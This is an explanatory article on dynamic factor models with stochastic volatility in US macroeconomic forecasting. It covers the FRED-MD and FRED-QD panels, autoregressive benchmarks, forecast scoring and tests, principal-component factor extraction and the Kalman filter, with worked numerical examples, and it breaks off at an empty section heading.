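# Dynamic factor models with stochastic volatility in macroeconomic forecasting, and their use as benchmarks

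## Forecasting many economic series and scoring the forecasts

A dynamic factor model describes many time series at once. It explains their shared movements by a few unobserved common factors and assigns the rest of each series to its own idiosyncratic component. Central banks use such models to forecast output, employment and prices. In the version with stochastic volatility, the typical size of the shocks also drifts over time, so forecast ranges can widen in turbulent years and narrow in calm ones. Researchers also use the model as a benchmark, presenting a new method as an advance if its errors are smaller. Factor models themselves are usually compared with a much simpler benchmark, a forecast of each series from its own recent past.

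The models exist because an ordinary regression on many economic series can have more coefficients than observations. FRED-MD, a public panel of monthly US economic series, held 126 series and 807 months in its April 2026 file, according to macroforecast's *FRED-MD*, a page in the documentation of a forecasting software package. A regression that predicts industrial production from the last twelve months of every series has 126 × 12 = 1,512 coefficients, but only about 800 months of data to estimate them. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the past perfectly, so least squares has no unique solution.

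Forecasting all the series together is harder than forecasting each one separately. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts every series from the past values of all of them, so the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of series, as Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*. With 126 series and 12 lags, a VAR has 190,512 lag coefficients. Some forecasters shrink most of these toward zero. Others use a factor model, which compresses the panel into a handful of factors and forecasts from those. The factors are usually estimated by principal components, a standard method for summarising many series by a few.

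### FRED-MD and FRED-QD

For about twenty years researchers assembled such panels by hand. James Stock and Mark Watson collected 76 monthly series in 1996 and later 215, and a 132-series version from 2005 became a common starting point. Updating it took judgement. For example, one oil price series ended in July 2013 and its replacement began only in 1986, so anyone who wanted fifty years of oil prices had to splice the two. Much of the data came from a subscription service whose licence forbade redistribution. McCracken and Ng (2015) explain in *FRED-MD* that two researchers could start from the same raw data and end up analysing different data.

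Michael McCracken, of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and Serena Ng, of Columbia University, built FRED-MD to solve this problem. The bank's data staff update it monthly from FRED, the bank's public database, and handle splicing and discontinued series. It began with 134 series. The table lists its 2026 contents by group, with the transformation the official file assigns most often in each.

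| Group | Series | Example | Most common transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 | Industrial production | Change in the logarithm |
| Labour market | 31 | Payroll employment | Change in the logarithm |
| Housing | 10 | Housing starts | Logarithm |
| Consumption, orders, inventories | 10 | Retail sales | Change in the logarithm |
| Money and credit | 13 | M2 money stock | Change in the change of the logarithm |
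| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | Federal funds rate | Change |
| Prices | 20 | Consumer price index | Change in the change of the logarithm |
| Stock market | 4 | S&P 500 | Change in the logarithm |

FRED-MD does not include GDP because GDP is quarterly. *FRED-QD* (McCracken and Ng, 2021) added a quarterly panel of 248 series in 14 groups, including the national accounts and the balance sheets of households and firms. By 2026 the panel had 245 series and 269 quarters, according to macroforecast's *FRED-QD* page.

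Forecasts from the new panel, FRED-MD, were about as accurate as those from the older proprietary data. When McCracken and Ng forecast output, employment and inflation with the same single factor from each dataset, the mean squared errors differed by no more than about two percent. Researchers can now run competing methods on the same panel, so they no longer have to guess whether a rival's better result came from the method or from the data.

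Forecast results from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same data, and often they don't. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) uses 105 of the 248 FRED-QD series, while *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) uses the whole panel, two lags of each variable and 100 linear trends. *fev-bench* (2025), a general forecasting benchmark, builds its FRED-MD tasks on the August 2025 file, which differs from the FRED-MD file in an older collection of forecasting data. Readers therefore need to check the file date, the series and the test period before comparing error ratios from two papers that use FRED-MD.

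### Why forecasters work with growth rates

Most economic series trend. Industrial production in 2026 is several times its 1959 level, and a regression of one trending series on another can show a close fit even when the two have nothing to do with each other. Forecasters therefore transform each series until it fluctuates around a stable mean with a stable spread, a property called stationarity. For production or employment the change in the logarithm usually does it, which is very nearly the growth rate. McCracken and Ng define their target for a horizon of $h$ months as average annualised growth:

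$$y^h_{t+h} = \frac{1200}{h}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{IP_{t+h}}{IP_t}\right).$$

If the production index rises from 100 to 100.5 in one month, the formula gives 1200 × ln(1.005), or about 6 percent a year.

Prices are a harder case because economists disagree about whether inflation, the change in the log price level, is stationary. The official FRED-MD codes treat inflation as nonstationary and difference it again, so a model that uses them forecasts the change in inflation. When McCracken and Ng used statistical tests to choose the codes for FRED-QD, forecasts of price series typically improved, which they connect to other studies in which treating inflation as stationary worked better. For real and financial series, the original codes more often did better. Differencing also discards information about levels, such as a stable long-run relation between two series, which could help predict how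 a gap between them closes.

### The autoregression as a benchmark

An autoregression of order $p$, or AR(p), predicts the next value of a series from its own last $p$ values:

$$y_{t+1} = \alpha + \phi_1 y_t + \phi_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The forecaster estimates the constant $\alpha$ and the coefficients $\phi_i$ by least squares. The error $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the next value that cannot be predicted from the series' own past. The forecaster usually chooses the number of lags $p$ with an information criterion, which weighs the improvement in fit from each extra lag against a penalty for adding it.

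Forecasts more than one step ahead can be iterated or direct. An iterated forecast applies the one-step equation repeatedly, treating each prediction as data for the next. With $p=1$, $\alpha=1$, $\phi_1=0.5$ and current growth of 4 percent, the forecasts are 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, approaching the long-run mean of 2. A direct forecast regresses growth over the next $h$ months directly on current and past values, with a separate regression for each horizon.

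In theory, iterated forecasts use the data more efficiently if the one-step equation is right, but they compound the mistake if it is wrong, and a short autoregression is very unlikely to be exactly right. Much of the theoretical literature therefore favoured direct forecasts. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) compared the two on 170 monthly US series at horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Iterated forecasts usually had smaller errors, by modest margins that grew with the horizon. Direct forecasts did better for wages, prices and money when the iterated model had few lags, but not when it had many. The wrong type of benchmark can therefore be too easy to beat. For inflation, beating only a four-lag iterated forecast is weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

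A small autoregression is hard to beat because it has perhaps five coefficients and hundreds of months to estimate them from, so estimation error is tiny. It also captures persistence, which accounts for a good share of the predictable part of a monthly series. A larger model must add information that the series' own past lacks, and the gain must outweigh the error from estimating more coefficients. Simple methods of this family are still competitive. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) forecast 101 FRED-MD series in raw levels from January 2025 to June 2026. AutoARIMA, a routine that selects an autoregression with optional differencing and moving-average terms, had the lowest average scaled error, 0.540, against 0.607 for Google's TimesFM-3, a neural network pretrained on very many series. The difference was not statistically significant in the paper's tests, and eighteen months is a short window.

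### Scoring a point forecast

Researchers cannot wait decades to see how well a new model forecasts, so they test it on past data. In a pseudo-out-of-sample test, they pick a date, estimate the model on earlier data only, forecast, move one period forward and repeat. In the Marcellino test, the forecasts for January to December 1985 used only data through December 1984, both to estimate the models and to choose lag lengths. Most of its series start in 1959 and its forecasts start in 1979, which leaves twenty years of data for the first estimate. The choice of test period strongly affects the results. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* scores forecasts from 2007 to 2022, then scores them again only through the end of 2019 because the pandemic quarters are so extreme.

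The usual score is the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE). For $P$ forecasts with errors $e_t$,

$$\text{RMSFE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P} e_t^2}\,.$$

Squaring makes one large miss cost more than several small ones. Dividing a model's RMSFE by the benchmark's gives the RMSFE ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that the model was more accurate. Here is a small invented example with four quarters of GDP growth, in percent:

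| Quarter | Outcome | AR forecast | AR error² | Factor forecast | Factor error² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 9.00 | 1.0 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The squared errors sum to 11.25 for the autoregression and 7 for the factor model. Their RMSFEs are √(11.25/4) = 1.68 and √(7/4) = 1.32, so the ratio is 0.79, a 21 percent improvement. Without the third quarter, when output fell, the sums are 2.25 and 3, and the ratio is √(3/2.25) = 1.15. The factor model was no better than the autoregression in any of the other three quarters and worse in one of them, which the ratio for all four quarters does not show.

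Some papers report ratios of mean squared errors without taking the square root, which makes the same gain look bigger. For forecasts of industrial production one month ahead since 1970, McCracken and Ng found that adding one factor to an autoregression gave a ratio of 0.88, or 0.94 as an RMSFE ratio. For core inflation (inflation without food and energy) twelve months ahead since 1990, adding the factor made the forecasts worse, with a ratio of 1.79, or 1.34 as an RMSFE ratio.

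### Is the difference luck?

The standard check is the Diebold-Mariano test. It takes the difference in squared errors at each date, $d_t = e_{A,t}^2 - e_{B,t}^2$, and asks whether its average is too far from zero to be chance:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / P}}\,.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\hat V$ is its estimated long-run variance, which allows for the errors shared by overlapping forecasts several months ahead. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution, and values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level. In the four-quarter example, the average difference is 1.06 with a standard error of about 1.3 (ignoring overlap). The statistic is 0.8, so the 21 percent improvement is not statistically significant.

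The test has a known weakness when it compares an autoregression with a factor-augmented autoregression, which is the comparison that matters here. The second model is the first with factors added, so the two are nested, meaning that the small model is a special case of the large one. If the factors have no predictive value, the models' true forecasts coincide, the difference $d_t$ shrinks toward zero everywhere, and the normal distribution is no longer the right reference. The large model also estimates coefficients whose true value is zero, which adds noise, so it should forecast slightly worse even when the hypothesis holds.

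McCracken and Ng handle this by using two tests. They apply Diebold-Mariano to models with factors from different datasets, where neither model contains the other. Against the plain autoregression they use a statistic called MSE-F,

$$\text{MSE-F} = P \times \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{small}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{large}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{large}}}\,,$$

and find its critical values by bootstrap: they generate many artificial histories in which the factors have no predictive value and see how large the statistic gets by accident.

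Many papers run the ordinary test anyway. In *DMARIANO*, a thread on a statistical software forum, a co-author of McCracken's says that their simulations favour the bootstrap, but that the ordinary test is conservative at short horizons. If it rejects the small model in favour of the large one, the large one is probably more accurate. A failure to reject is much less informative. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, instead add a small random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the statistic, so that researchers don't first have to establish whether the models overlap.

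No version of the test corrects for running it many times. McCracken and Ng made 96 comparisons between datasets and found 9 significant differences. At the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about five.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A density forecast gives a probability for every possible outcome, and a squared error cannot grade it. The most common score is the continuous ranked probability score, CRPS. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution, so that $F(z)$ is the probability of an outcome at or below $z$, and $y$ is the outcome, then

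$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz\,,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 when $z$ has reached the outcome and 0 before that. A perfect forecast would jump from 0 to 1 exactly at $y$ and score zero. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number the score reduces to the absolute error, so CRPS has the units of the series itself.

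Suppose two normal forecasts of growth are both centred on 2 percent, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2. If growth turns out to be 2, the narrow forecast has the better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), 0.23 against 0.47, where lower is better. If growth turns out to be 5, the wide forecast scores better, 1.99 against 2.44. RMSFE rates the two equally because it uses only the centre of each forecast. Stochastic volatility is meant to narrow the forecast distribution in calm periods and widen it in volatile ones.

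Other studies score a list of quantiles with the pinball loss. For the 10 percent quantile, the loss is 0.1 per unit when the outcome lands above the quantile and 0.9 per unit when it lands below. Averaged over all quantiles and doubled, the pinball loss is the CRPS. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of the risk of low growth, scores 19 quantiles at 70 dates. Because the 19 scores for the same quarter are not independent, it averages over blocks of neighbouring quantiles before testing, which leaves 70 observations per block.

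### Revisions, vintages and the uneven end of the data

Agencies revise their figures, sometimes for years, so the 2008 numbers in a 2026 file are not the ones a forecaster had in 2008. No statistic can correct for this in a pseudo-out-of-sample test on today's file. A real-time test instead estimates each forecast on the vintage of its own day, which is the dataset as it stood on that date. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers monthly vintages back to August 1999 for FRED-MD and May 2018 for FRED-QD.

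Even FRED-MD's vintages do not perfectly preserve the data available at the time. The St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD* log records that the panel lost seven purchasing-manager survey series in June 2016 because their owner asked for their removal, and that staff deleted a stock price index from all vintages in April 2024. A researcher who downloads the 2010 vintage today therefore lacks an index that forecasters had in 2010.

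Series are also published with different delays, so the most recent quarter is often incomplete, a problem forecasters call the ragged edge. Interest rates are available at once, while some balance-sheet figures take more than two months. The FRED-QD vintages for July, August and September 2019 lacked 41, 18 and 0 of the values for the second quarter. A government shutdown delays more series, and the January 2019 vintage lacked 87 values for the previous quarter, when about 40 is normal. Dropping every incomplete series discards much of the panel, and dropping the incomplete quarter discards the newest information, so a practical model has to handle missing values.

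Real-time testing still requires choosing which published figure to treat as the true value. *MACROCAST* (2026) scores its forecasts against the vintage from about six months after each target month, late enough to avoid the noisy first release and early enough to keep later revisions out of the forecast error. *Reading the Room with AI* applies a release-lag rule set before any results were known and does not fill gaps from later vintages. It then runs the comparison on both real-time and final data and subtracts one set of loss differences from the other, date by date, to measure directly how much a model's advantage depends on figures unavailable at the time.

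## Extracting common factors and forecasting with them

A factor model splits every series in a panel into two parts. Let $X_{it}$ be series $i$ in period $t$, already transformed to be stationary and rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Then

$$X_{it} = B_i f_t + v_{it}.$$

Here $f_t$ is a vector of a small number $r$ of common factors shared by every series, $B_i$ holds the loadings of series $i$, and $v_{it}$ is its idiosyncratic component. For example, if there is one factor, with a loading of 0.9 on employment growth and 0.1 on an exchange rate, a one-unit rise in the factor raises employment growth by 0.9 of its standard deviation and the exchange rate by only 0.1 of its own. The forecaster cannot observe $f_t$ and has to infer both the factors and the loadings from the panel.

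This static form leaves open how the factors move over time. The dynamic form adds a second equation, a vector autoregression for the factors:

$$f_t = \Phi_1 f_{t-1} + \dots + \Phi_p f_{t-p} + u_t.$$

With three factors and two lags, the second equation has 18 coefficients, far fewer than a vector autoregression on the series themselves.

Some series respond to a factor with a delay. If hiring depends on this month's factor and last month's, the model can include $f_t$ and $f_{t-1}$ as two separate static factors without changing the first equation. One underlying factor can therefore appear as two in an estimate.

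### From mental tests to large panels

Barigozzi and Hallin (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, trace the method to psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman used an unobserved general ability to explain why people's scores on different mental tests were correlated. In 1977 John Geweke and, separately, Thomas Sargent and Christopher Sims extended factor analysis to economic time series. The economic idea was older, since Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell had described the business cycle in 1946 as expansions and contractions that occur at about the same time in many activities.

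The early models were small. Researchers fitted them by maximum likelihood, which needs a complete model of every series, so each added series brings more parameters. They also assumed that the idiosyncratic components of different series are uncorrelated, which defines an exact factor model.

The best-known small model is the coincident index of James Stock and Mark Watson. It extracted one factor from four monthly series: employment, industrial production, manufacturing and trade sales, and personal income less transfers. The National Bureau of Economic Research published it every month from May 1989 to December 2003. Stock and Watson (2016) report in *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics* that the index and its companion recession model detected the 1990 recession in real time but had not forecast it six months ahead.

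The weaker assumption that large panels needed came from finance. In 1983 Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild showed that common and idiosyncratic parts can still be told apart when the idiosyncratic parts are mildly correlated, provided the number of series is very large. Two groups built on this around 2000. Mario Forni, Marc Hallin, Marco Lippi and Lucrezia Reichlin kept the lagged loadings of the 1977 models. Their first method averaged over future as well as past values, so it worked badly at the end of the sample, where forecasts start. In 2005 they published a version suited to forecasting. Stock and Watson used ordinary principal components, which are simpler to compute and became the usual choice. Published indexes came to include more series as a result. The Chicago Fed's activity index, released since January 2001, is the first principal component of 85 series, and the first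 version of EuroCOIN, an index for the euro area, used 951.

### Principal components by hand

Here is an invented panel of three growth rates, in percent, over five quarters, with their standardised values and the factor extracted from them by principal components.

| Quarter | Production | Employment | Sales | Production (std.) | Employment (std.) | Sales (std.) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
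| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 | −1 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.39 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.17 |

The first step is to subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation. Otherwise sales, which vary four times as widely as employment here, would dominate the extracted factors.

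The second step is to choose the loadings and the factor together so that they leave the smallest squared errors:

$$V = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(X_{it} - B_i f_t\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of series and $T$ the number of periods. This looks awkward because both terms in the product are unknown, but a computer can alternate. Given a guess at the factor, a regression of each series on it gives the loadings. Given the loadings, a regression across the series at each date gives a better factor. Starting from equal weights on the three series, the weight on sales relative to the other two goes 0.80, 0.72, 0.69 and settles at 0.67. Sales get less weight because their correlation with each of the other series is only 0.3, while production and employment have a correlation of 0.7.

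There is also a direct route. The weights (3, 3, 2) are an eigenvector of the table of correlations, which means that multiplying the table by them returns the same weights, scaled up:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.7 & 0.3\\ 0.7 & 1 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\\2\end{pmatrix} = 1.9\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The multiplier, 1.9, is the eigenvalue. Three standardised series have a total variance of 3, so the factor explains 1.9/3, or 63 percent, of it. Scaling the weights so that their squares average one gives loadings of 1.11, 1.11 and 0.74. The factor is then the average of the three series, each multiplied by its loading.

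In the fifth quarter, sales jumped while production and employment were below average. The factor is −0.17, so the common part of sales is 0.74 × −0.17 = −0.13. The standardised value of sales was 1.41, which leaves an idiosyncratic part of 1.54. The model therefore attributes the jump entirely to movements specific to sales, but with only three series this attribution is not very reliable.

### Why many series help

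*Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* motivates factor forecasts with the problem of choosing a measure of real activity. Economists often use real activity to predict inflation, but they can measure it in several ways, such as by unemployment or capacity utilisation. Pooling these measures instead of picking one largely cancels the movements peculiar to each series.

Suppose the factor has variance one, and every series has a loading of 0.6 and an independent idiosyncratic component with standard deviation 0.8. The factor accounts for 36 percent of the variance of any single series. In an average of $N$ series, the standard deviation of the factor's contribution stays at 0.6 while that of the idiosyncratic part falls to $0.8/\sqrt{N}$, so the factor accounts for 69 percent of the variance with four series and 98 percent with a hundred. A longer history of the same four series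 improves the estimates of the loadings but does not raise the 69 percent, because each month's factor must still be estimated from four noisy observations.

Idiosyncratic parts cancel less completely when they move together. If each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the share for a hundred series drops to 84 percent, and adding more series cannot raise it above 85 percent. Such correlation is normal in economic data. For example, different measures of the money supply can stay correlated after the forecaster removes the common factors. In *Implications of Dynamic Factor Models for VAR Analysis*, Stock and Watson (2005) rejected the exact model on US data and found support for the approximate one, which allows limited correlation.

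The choice of series therefore matters as well as their number. In their 2016 survey, Stock and Watson start with 207 quarterly series but estimate the factors from 139. They leave out totals such as GDP and overall industrial production when the panel contains their components, because including both would count the same idiosyncratic movements twice.

A plain average would also estimate the factor poorly if some loadings were negative. Unemployment rises when output falls, so averaging the two would cancel out the factor. Principal components avoid this by weighting each series by its loading, including its sign.

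### Rotation, sign and scale

Many sets of factors fit the data equally well, so the true set can't be identified from the data alone. In the three-series example, every product $B_i f_t$ stays the same if we double the factor and halve the loadings, or if we flip the signs of both. Software may therefore report the fourth-quarter slump as +1.39. The scaling rule above fixes the factor's size, and researchers usually fix its sign by hand.

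With two or more factors, they can also be mixed. If $f_1$ tracks activity and $f_2$ tracks prices, then

$$B_1 f_1 + B_2 f_2 = \frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\,(f_1+f_2) + \frac{B_1-B_2}{2}\,(f_1-f_2),$$

so the sum and the difference of the two factors fit the panel exactly as well as the originals. In general, any invertible matrix $Q$ gives new factors $Qf_t$ with loadings $BQ^{-1}$ and the same fit.

The choice of mixture affects how the factors are interpreted but not the forecasts, because a regression on $f_1+f_2$ and $f_1-f_2$ produces the same fitted values as a regression on $f_1$ and $f_2$. Principal components use the mixture in which the factors are uncorrelated and the first explains as much variance as possible, a convention that does not tie any factor to an economic cause. Researchers who want to label the factors can use another convention, which ties each factor to a series. For example,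 if the oil price has a loading of one on the first factor and zero on the others, the first factor is the common part of the oil price.

### How many factors, and what they represent

Each extra factor improves the fit, so the forecaster needs a rule for stopping. The standard rule comes from Jushan Bai and Serena Ng (2002), who add a penalty for each factor to the logarithm of the remaining squared error. In a common version, the forecaster picks the $r$ that minimises

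$$IC(r) = \ln V_r + r\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\ln\bigl(\min(N,T)\bigr).$$

Stock and Watson applied it to 58 US series on real activity, such as sectoral production and employment, from 1959 to 2014. The first factor explained 38.5 percent of the variance, the second 10.3 and the third 4.4. The unexplained share $V_r$ falls from 1 to 0.615, 0.512 and 0.468, and its logarithm falls by 0.486, 0.183 and 0.090. With 58 series and 224 quarters the penalty is 0.088 per factor, which the reduction from the third factor barely exceeds. The fourth and fifth together lower the logarithm by 0.142, less than their combined penalty of 0.176, so the criterion selects three factors.

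Another rule is based on the largest ratio between one factor's contribution and the next. The first ratio is 38.5/10.3 = 3.7 and the second is 10.3/4.4 = 2.3, so this rule gives one factor for the same data. Stock and Watson call such ambiguity typical and recommend judgement. Estimates for broader US panels are higher. Stock and Watson found seven dynamic factors in their 2005 paper, for example. Barigozzi and Hallin warn that popular rules tend to find too many factors, for example when a factor affects only a subset of the series.

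A change in the loadings can also inflate the estimated number of factors. If most series start to respond differently to the same $r$ factors halfway through the sample, the full sample appears to have $2r$ factors. Several studies have found breaks in US data around 1984, when the economy became less volatile, and at the start of the 2007 recession. Small drifts in the loadings do less harm, because if they are unrelated across series, they average out much as the idiosyncratic parts do.

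The first factor in a US panel usually tracks real activity. Stock and Watson's single factor explains 73 percent of the variation in four-quarter GDP growth and 92 percent for total employment, although neither series was used to estimate the factor. Adding four more factors raises the figure for GDP to 88 percent. Their factors after the first mainly explain movements in particular disaggregated series. A panel that also contains prices and interest rates usually yields factors related to them.

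### Forecasting with a factor-augmented autoregression

The simplest way to forecast is to add the estimated factors to the autoregression:

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \gamma_{h,1}\, y_t + \dots + \gamma_{h,p}\, y_{t-p+1} + \beta_h \hat f_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}.$$

The forecaster extracts $\hat f_t$ from the whole panel, regresses the target $h$ months later on its own lags and the factors, and inserts the latest values to produce the forecast. With four lags, three factors and an intercept, the regression has eight coefficients. The forecaster runs a separate regression for each target and horizon. In a pseudo-out-of-sample test, the forecaster must repeat the extraction at every forecast date, because factors computed once from the full sample have weights that depend on later data.

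In *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002), Stock and Watson justified using estimated factors as if they were data. They proved that, as the numbers of series and periods both grow, the forecast converges to the one a forecaster would make knowing the true factors and coefficients. Bai and Ng later found that the estimation error in the factors is negligible when $N^2$ is large relative to $T$. FRED-MD has 126 series and about 800 periods, so $N^2$ is 15,876 and the condition appears to be easily met, provided the idiosyncratic components are not too closely related.

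These results assume that the factors are useful for predicting the target. Principal components are computed to explain the panel, without regard to the target, so a factor that explains much of the variance in housing series may have no value for forecasting inflation. *Dynamic Factor Models* (Doz and Fuleky, 2019) reviews several remedies. One discards series that fail a preliminary test of predictive power before extracting the factors. Another, by Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt, measures how each series moves with the target and uses the results to build the factors.

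### Forecasting with a state-space model and the Kalman filter

The second way treats the two equations at the start of this section as one model of the whole panel. This is a state-space model, in which the factors are the hidden state and the series are noisy measurements of it. The Kalman filter estimates the state one period at a time. In each period, it predicts the factors from their own past, then corrects the prediction with the new data, weighting the prediction and the data by their precision (one divided by the variance).

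Suppose a single factor follows $f_t = 0.8 f_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t$ has variance 0.34, and last month's estimate was 1.0 with variance 0.25. The prediction for this month is 0.8, with variance 0.8² × 0.25 + 0.34 = 0.5, so its precision is 2. Employment and production both have loadings of one and independent idiosyncratic components of variance one, so each observation has precision 1.

Employment comes out first, at −1. The new estimate is a weighted average,

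$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times (-1)}{2+1} = 0.2.$$

Production is published two weeks later, also at −1, and the factor estimate becomes (1.6 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.1, with variance 0.25. Retail sales, with a loading of 1.5, are still unpublished. The model's nowcast for them is 1.5 × −0.1 = −0.15, and its forecast of next month's factor is 0.8 × −0.1 = −0.08.

The missing sales figure needed no special treatment because its term drops out of the average, so the filter suits the ragged edge. Principal components need a complete panel, so McCracken and Ng fill the gaps by iteration. They set each missing value to the series' mean, extract the factors, replace the missing value with its common component, and repeat until the factors stop changing. Principal components also use only data from the same date, whereas the filter carries information forward from earlier months. The related Kalman smoother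 also uses later months to estimate past factors. The filter and principal components both assume that the reason a figure is missing is unrelated to the state of the economy.

The filter needs values for the loadings, the coefficients $\Phi$ and the variances. Maximum likelihood can estimate them for a small panel, and for a large one Catherine Doz, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin proposed a two-step method in 2011. The first step estimates the factors and loadings by principal components, then fits a vector autoregression to those factors to estimate $\Phi$. The second step runs the Kalman smoother once with these values to get better estimates of the factors. It treats the idiosyncratic components as uncorrelated with each other and over time, which is false for most economic data. Doz and her co-authors proved that the estimated factors still converge to the true ones, up to the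 usual rotation, as the numbers of series and time periods grow.

### Two forecasting methods, one label

Papers call both methods a DFM, partly because both start from the same equation for $X_{it}$. The word "dynamic" is also ambiguous. Barigozzi and Hallin note that it can describe lagged loadings, or factors that follow an autoregression while the loadings have no lags. A factor-augmented autoregression may have neither, since it needs no model of how the factors evolve.

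The difference is clearest for one factor and one target. Let the factor follow $f_t = \phi f_{t-1} + u_t$, and let the target's idiosyncratic component follow $v_t = \delta v_{t-1} + e_t$. The state-space model forecasts the two parts separately and adds them:

$$\hat X_{t+h} = B\phi^h f_t + \delta^h (X_t - B f_t) = B(\phi^h - \delta^h)\, f_t + \delta^h X_t.$$

The factor-augmented autoregression with one lag uses the same two predictors but leaves their coefficients free:

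$$\hat X_{t+h} = \beta_h f_t + \gamma_h X_t.$$

In the state-space model, $B$, $\phi$ and $\delta$ determine the coefficients at every horizon. With $B=1$, $\phi=0.8$ and $\delta=0.2$, the coefficient on the factor is 0.60 one month ahead and 0.50 three months ahead, while the coefficient on the target's own value falls from 0.20 to 0.01. The regression instead estimates a new pair of coefficients at each horizon. The trade-off is the same as between iterated and direct autoregressions, where the state-space model corresponds to the iterated one.

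| | Factor-augmented autoregression | State-space DFM |
|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster estimates | One regression per target and horizon | One model for the whole panel |
| Factor dynamics | Not needed | Vector autoregression |
| Longer horizons | Direct regression | Iteration of the one-step model |
| Missing recent data | Filled in before the regression | Handled within the Kalman filter |
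| Forecast range | From past regression errors | From the model's shock variances |

When a paper reports that its model beats "a DFM", that DFM may be an eight-coefficient regression or a joint model of a hundred series. A benchmark DFM with stochastic volatility is normally a state-space model, because the volatility enters through the shock variances.

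## Adding autoregressive errors and stochastic volatility

The two-step method of Doz and her co-authors ignores memory in the idiosyncratic components and assumes that their variance never changes. US data contradict both assumptions. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2016), in *Common Drifting Volatility in Large Bayesian VARs*, estimated the volatility of 14 major US series. Volatility was generally high in the 1970s, fell markedly from the early 1980s, and rose again at the start of the financial crisis. A DFM with SV therefore gives each idiosyncratic component its own autoregression and lets the variance of its shocks drift.

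### The model in four equations

Mumtaz and Velasco (2026), in *A Dynamic Factor Model for Level and Volatility*, write out the version that they use as a benchmark, with two or four factors and 105 quarterly US series:

$$X_{it} = B_i f_t + v_{it}$$

$$v_{it} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \rho_{i,\ell}\, v_{i,t-\ell} + \epsilon_{it}, \qquad \epsilon_{it} \sim N(0,\omega_{it})$$

$$\log \omega_{it} = \log \omega_{i,t-1} + \xi_{it}, \qquad \xi_{it} \sim N(0,q_i)$$

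$$f_t = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \Phi_j f_{t-j} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0,\Sigma_f)$$

The equation for $X_{it}$ still splits it into common and idiosyncratic parts, with loadings that stay constant over time. Without the common factors, the model would be 105 separate autoregressions with stochastic volatility.

The equation for $v_{it}$ captures persistence in the part of a series that the factors don't explain. If a series is 0.5 above the level the factors explain this quarter, and its persistence $\rho$ is 0.3, the model forecasts that it will be 0.15 above the level they explain next quarter. A model without this equation forecasts a deviation of zero. Omitting the equation also distorts the estimates of the factors. If car sales stay above their common component for a year, a filter that assumes errors are uncorrelated over time treats the four quarters as independent evidence about the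 factor, and pulls its estimate too far toward car sales.

The equation for $\log\omega_{it}$ lets the typical size of the shocks change over time. The logarithm keeps the variance positive and makes the changes proportional, so a move from 0.25 to 0.5 is as likely as a move from 1 to 2. The parameter $q_i$ sets how fast the variance changes. With $q_i = 0.04$, it typically changes by about 20 percent each quarter. With $q_i = 0$, it is constant, and every forecast range reflects the average volatility of the whole sample.

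The factors $f_t$ follow the usual vector autoregression, which the forecaster needs to iterate forecasts forward. The variance of the factor shocks, $\Sigma_f$, is constant in this benchmark, so only the idiosyncratic shocks have stochastic volatility.

A random walk has no average to return to, so the model's central forecast of log volatility at any horizon is its current value, but the uncertainty grows with the horizon. With $q_i = 0.04$, the 95 percent range for the variance eight quarters ahead runs from a third of today's value to three times it. Some models instead use a stationary autoregression, which pulls volatility back to a long-run average. If 90 percent of the gap between log variance and its average remains after one quarter, 43 percent remains after eight. The random walk suits economists who believe that changes in volatility are lasting. The choice may matter little for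 forecasting. Carriero and colleagues cite earlier work by Todd Clark and Francesco Ravazzolo in which the two versions performed about equally well.

### How stochastic volatility entered the factor model

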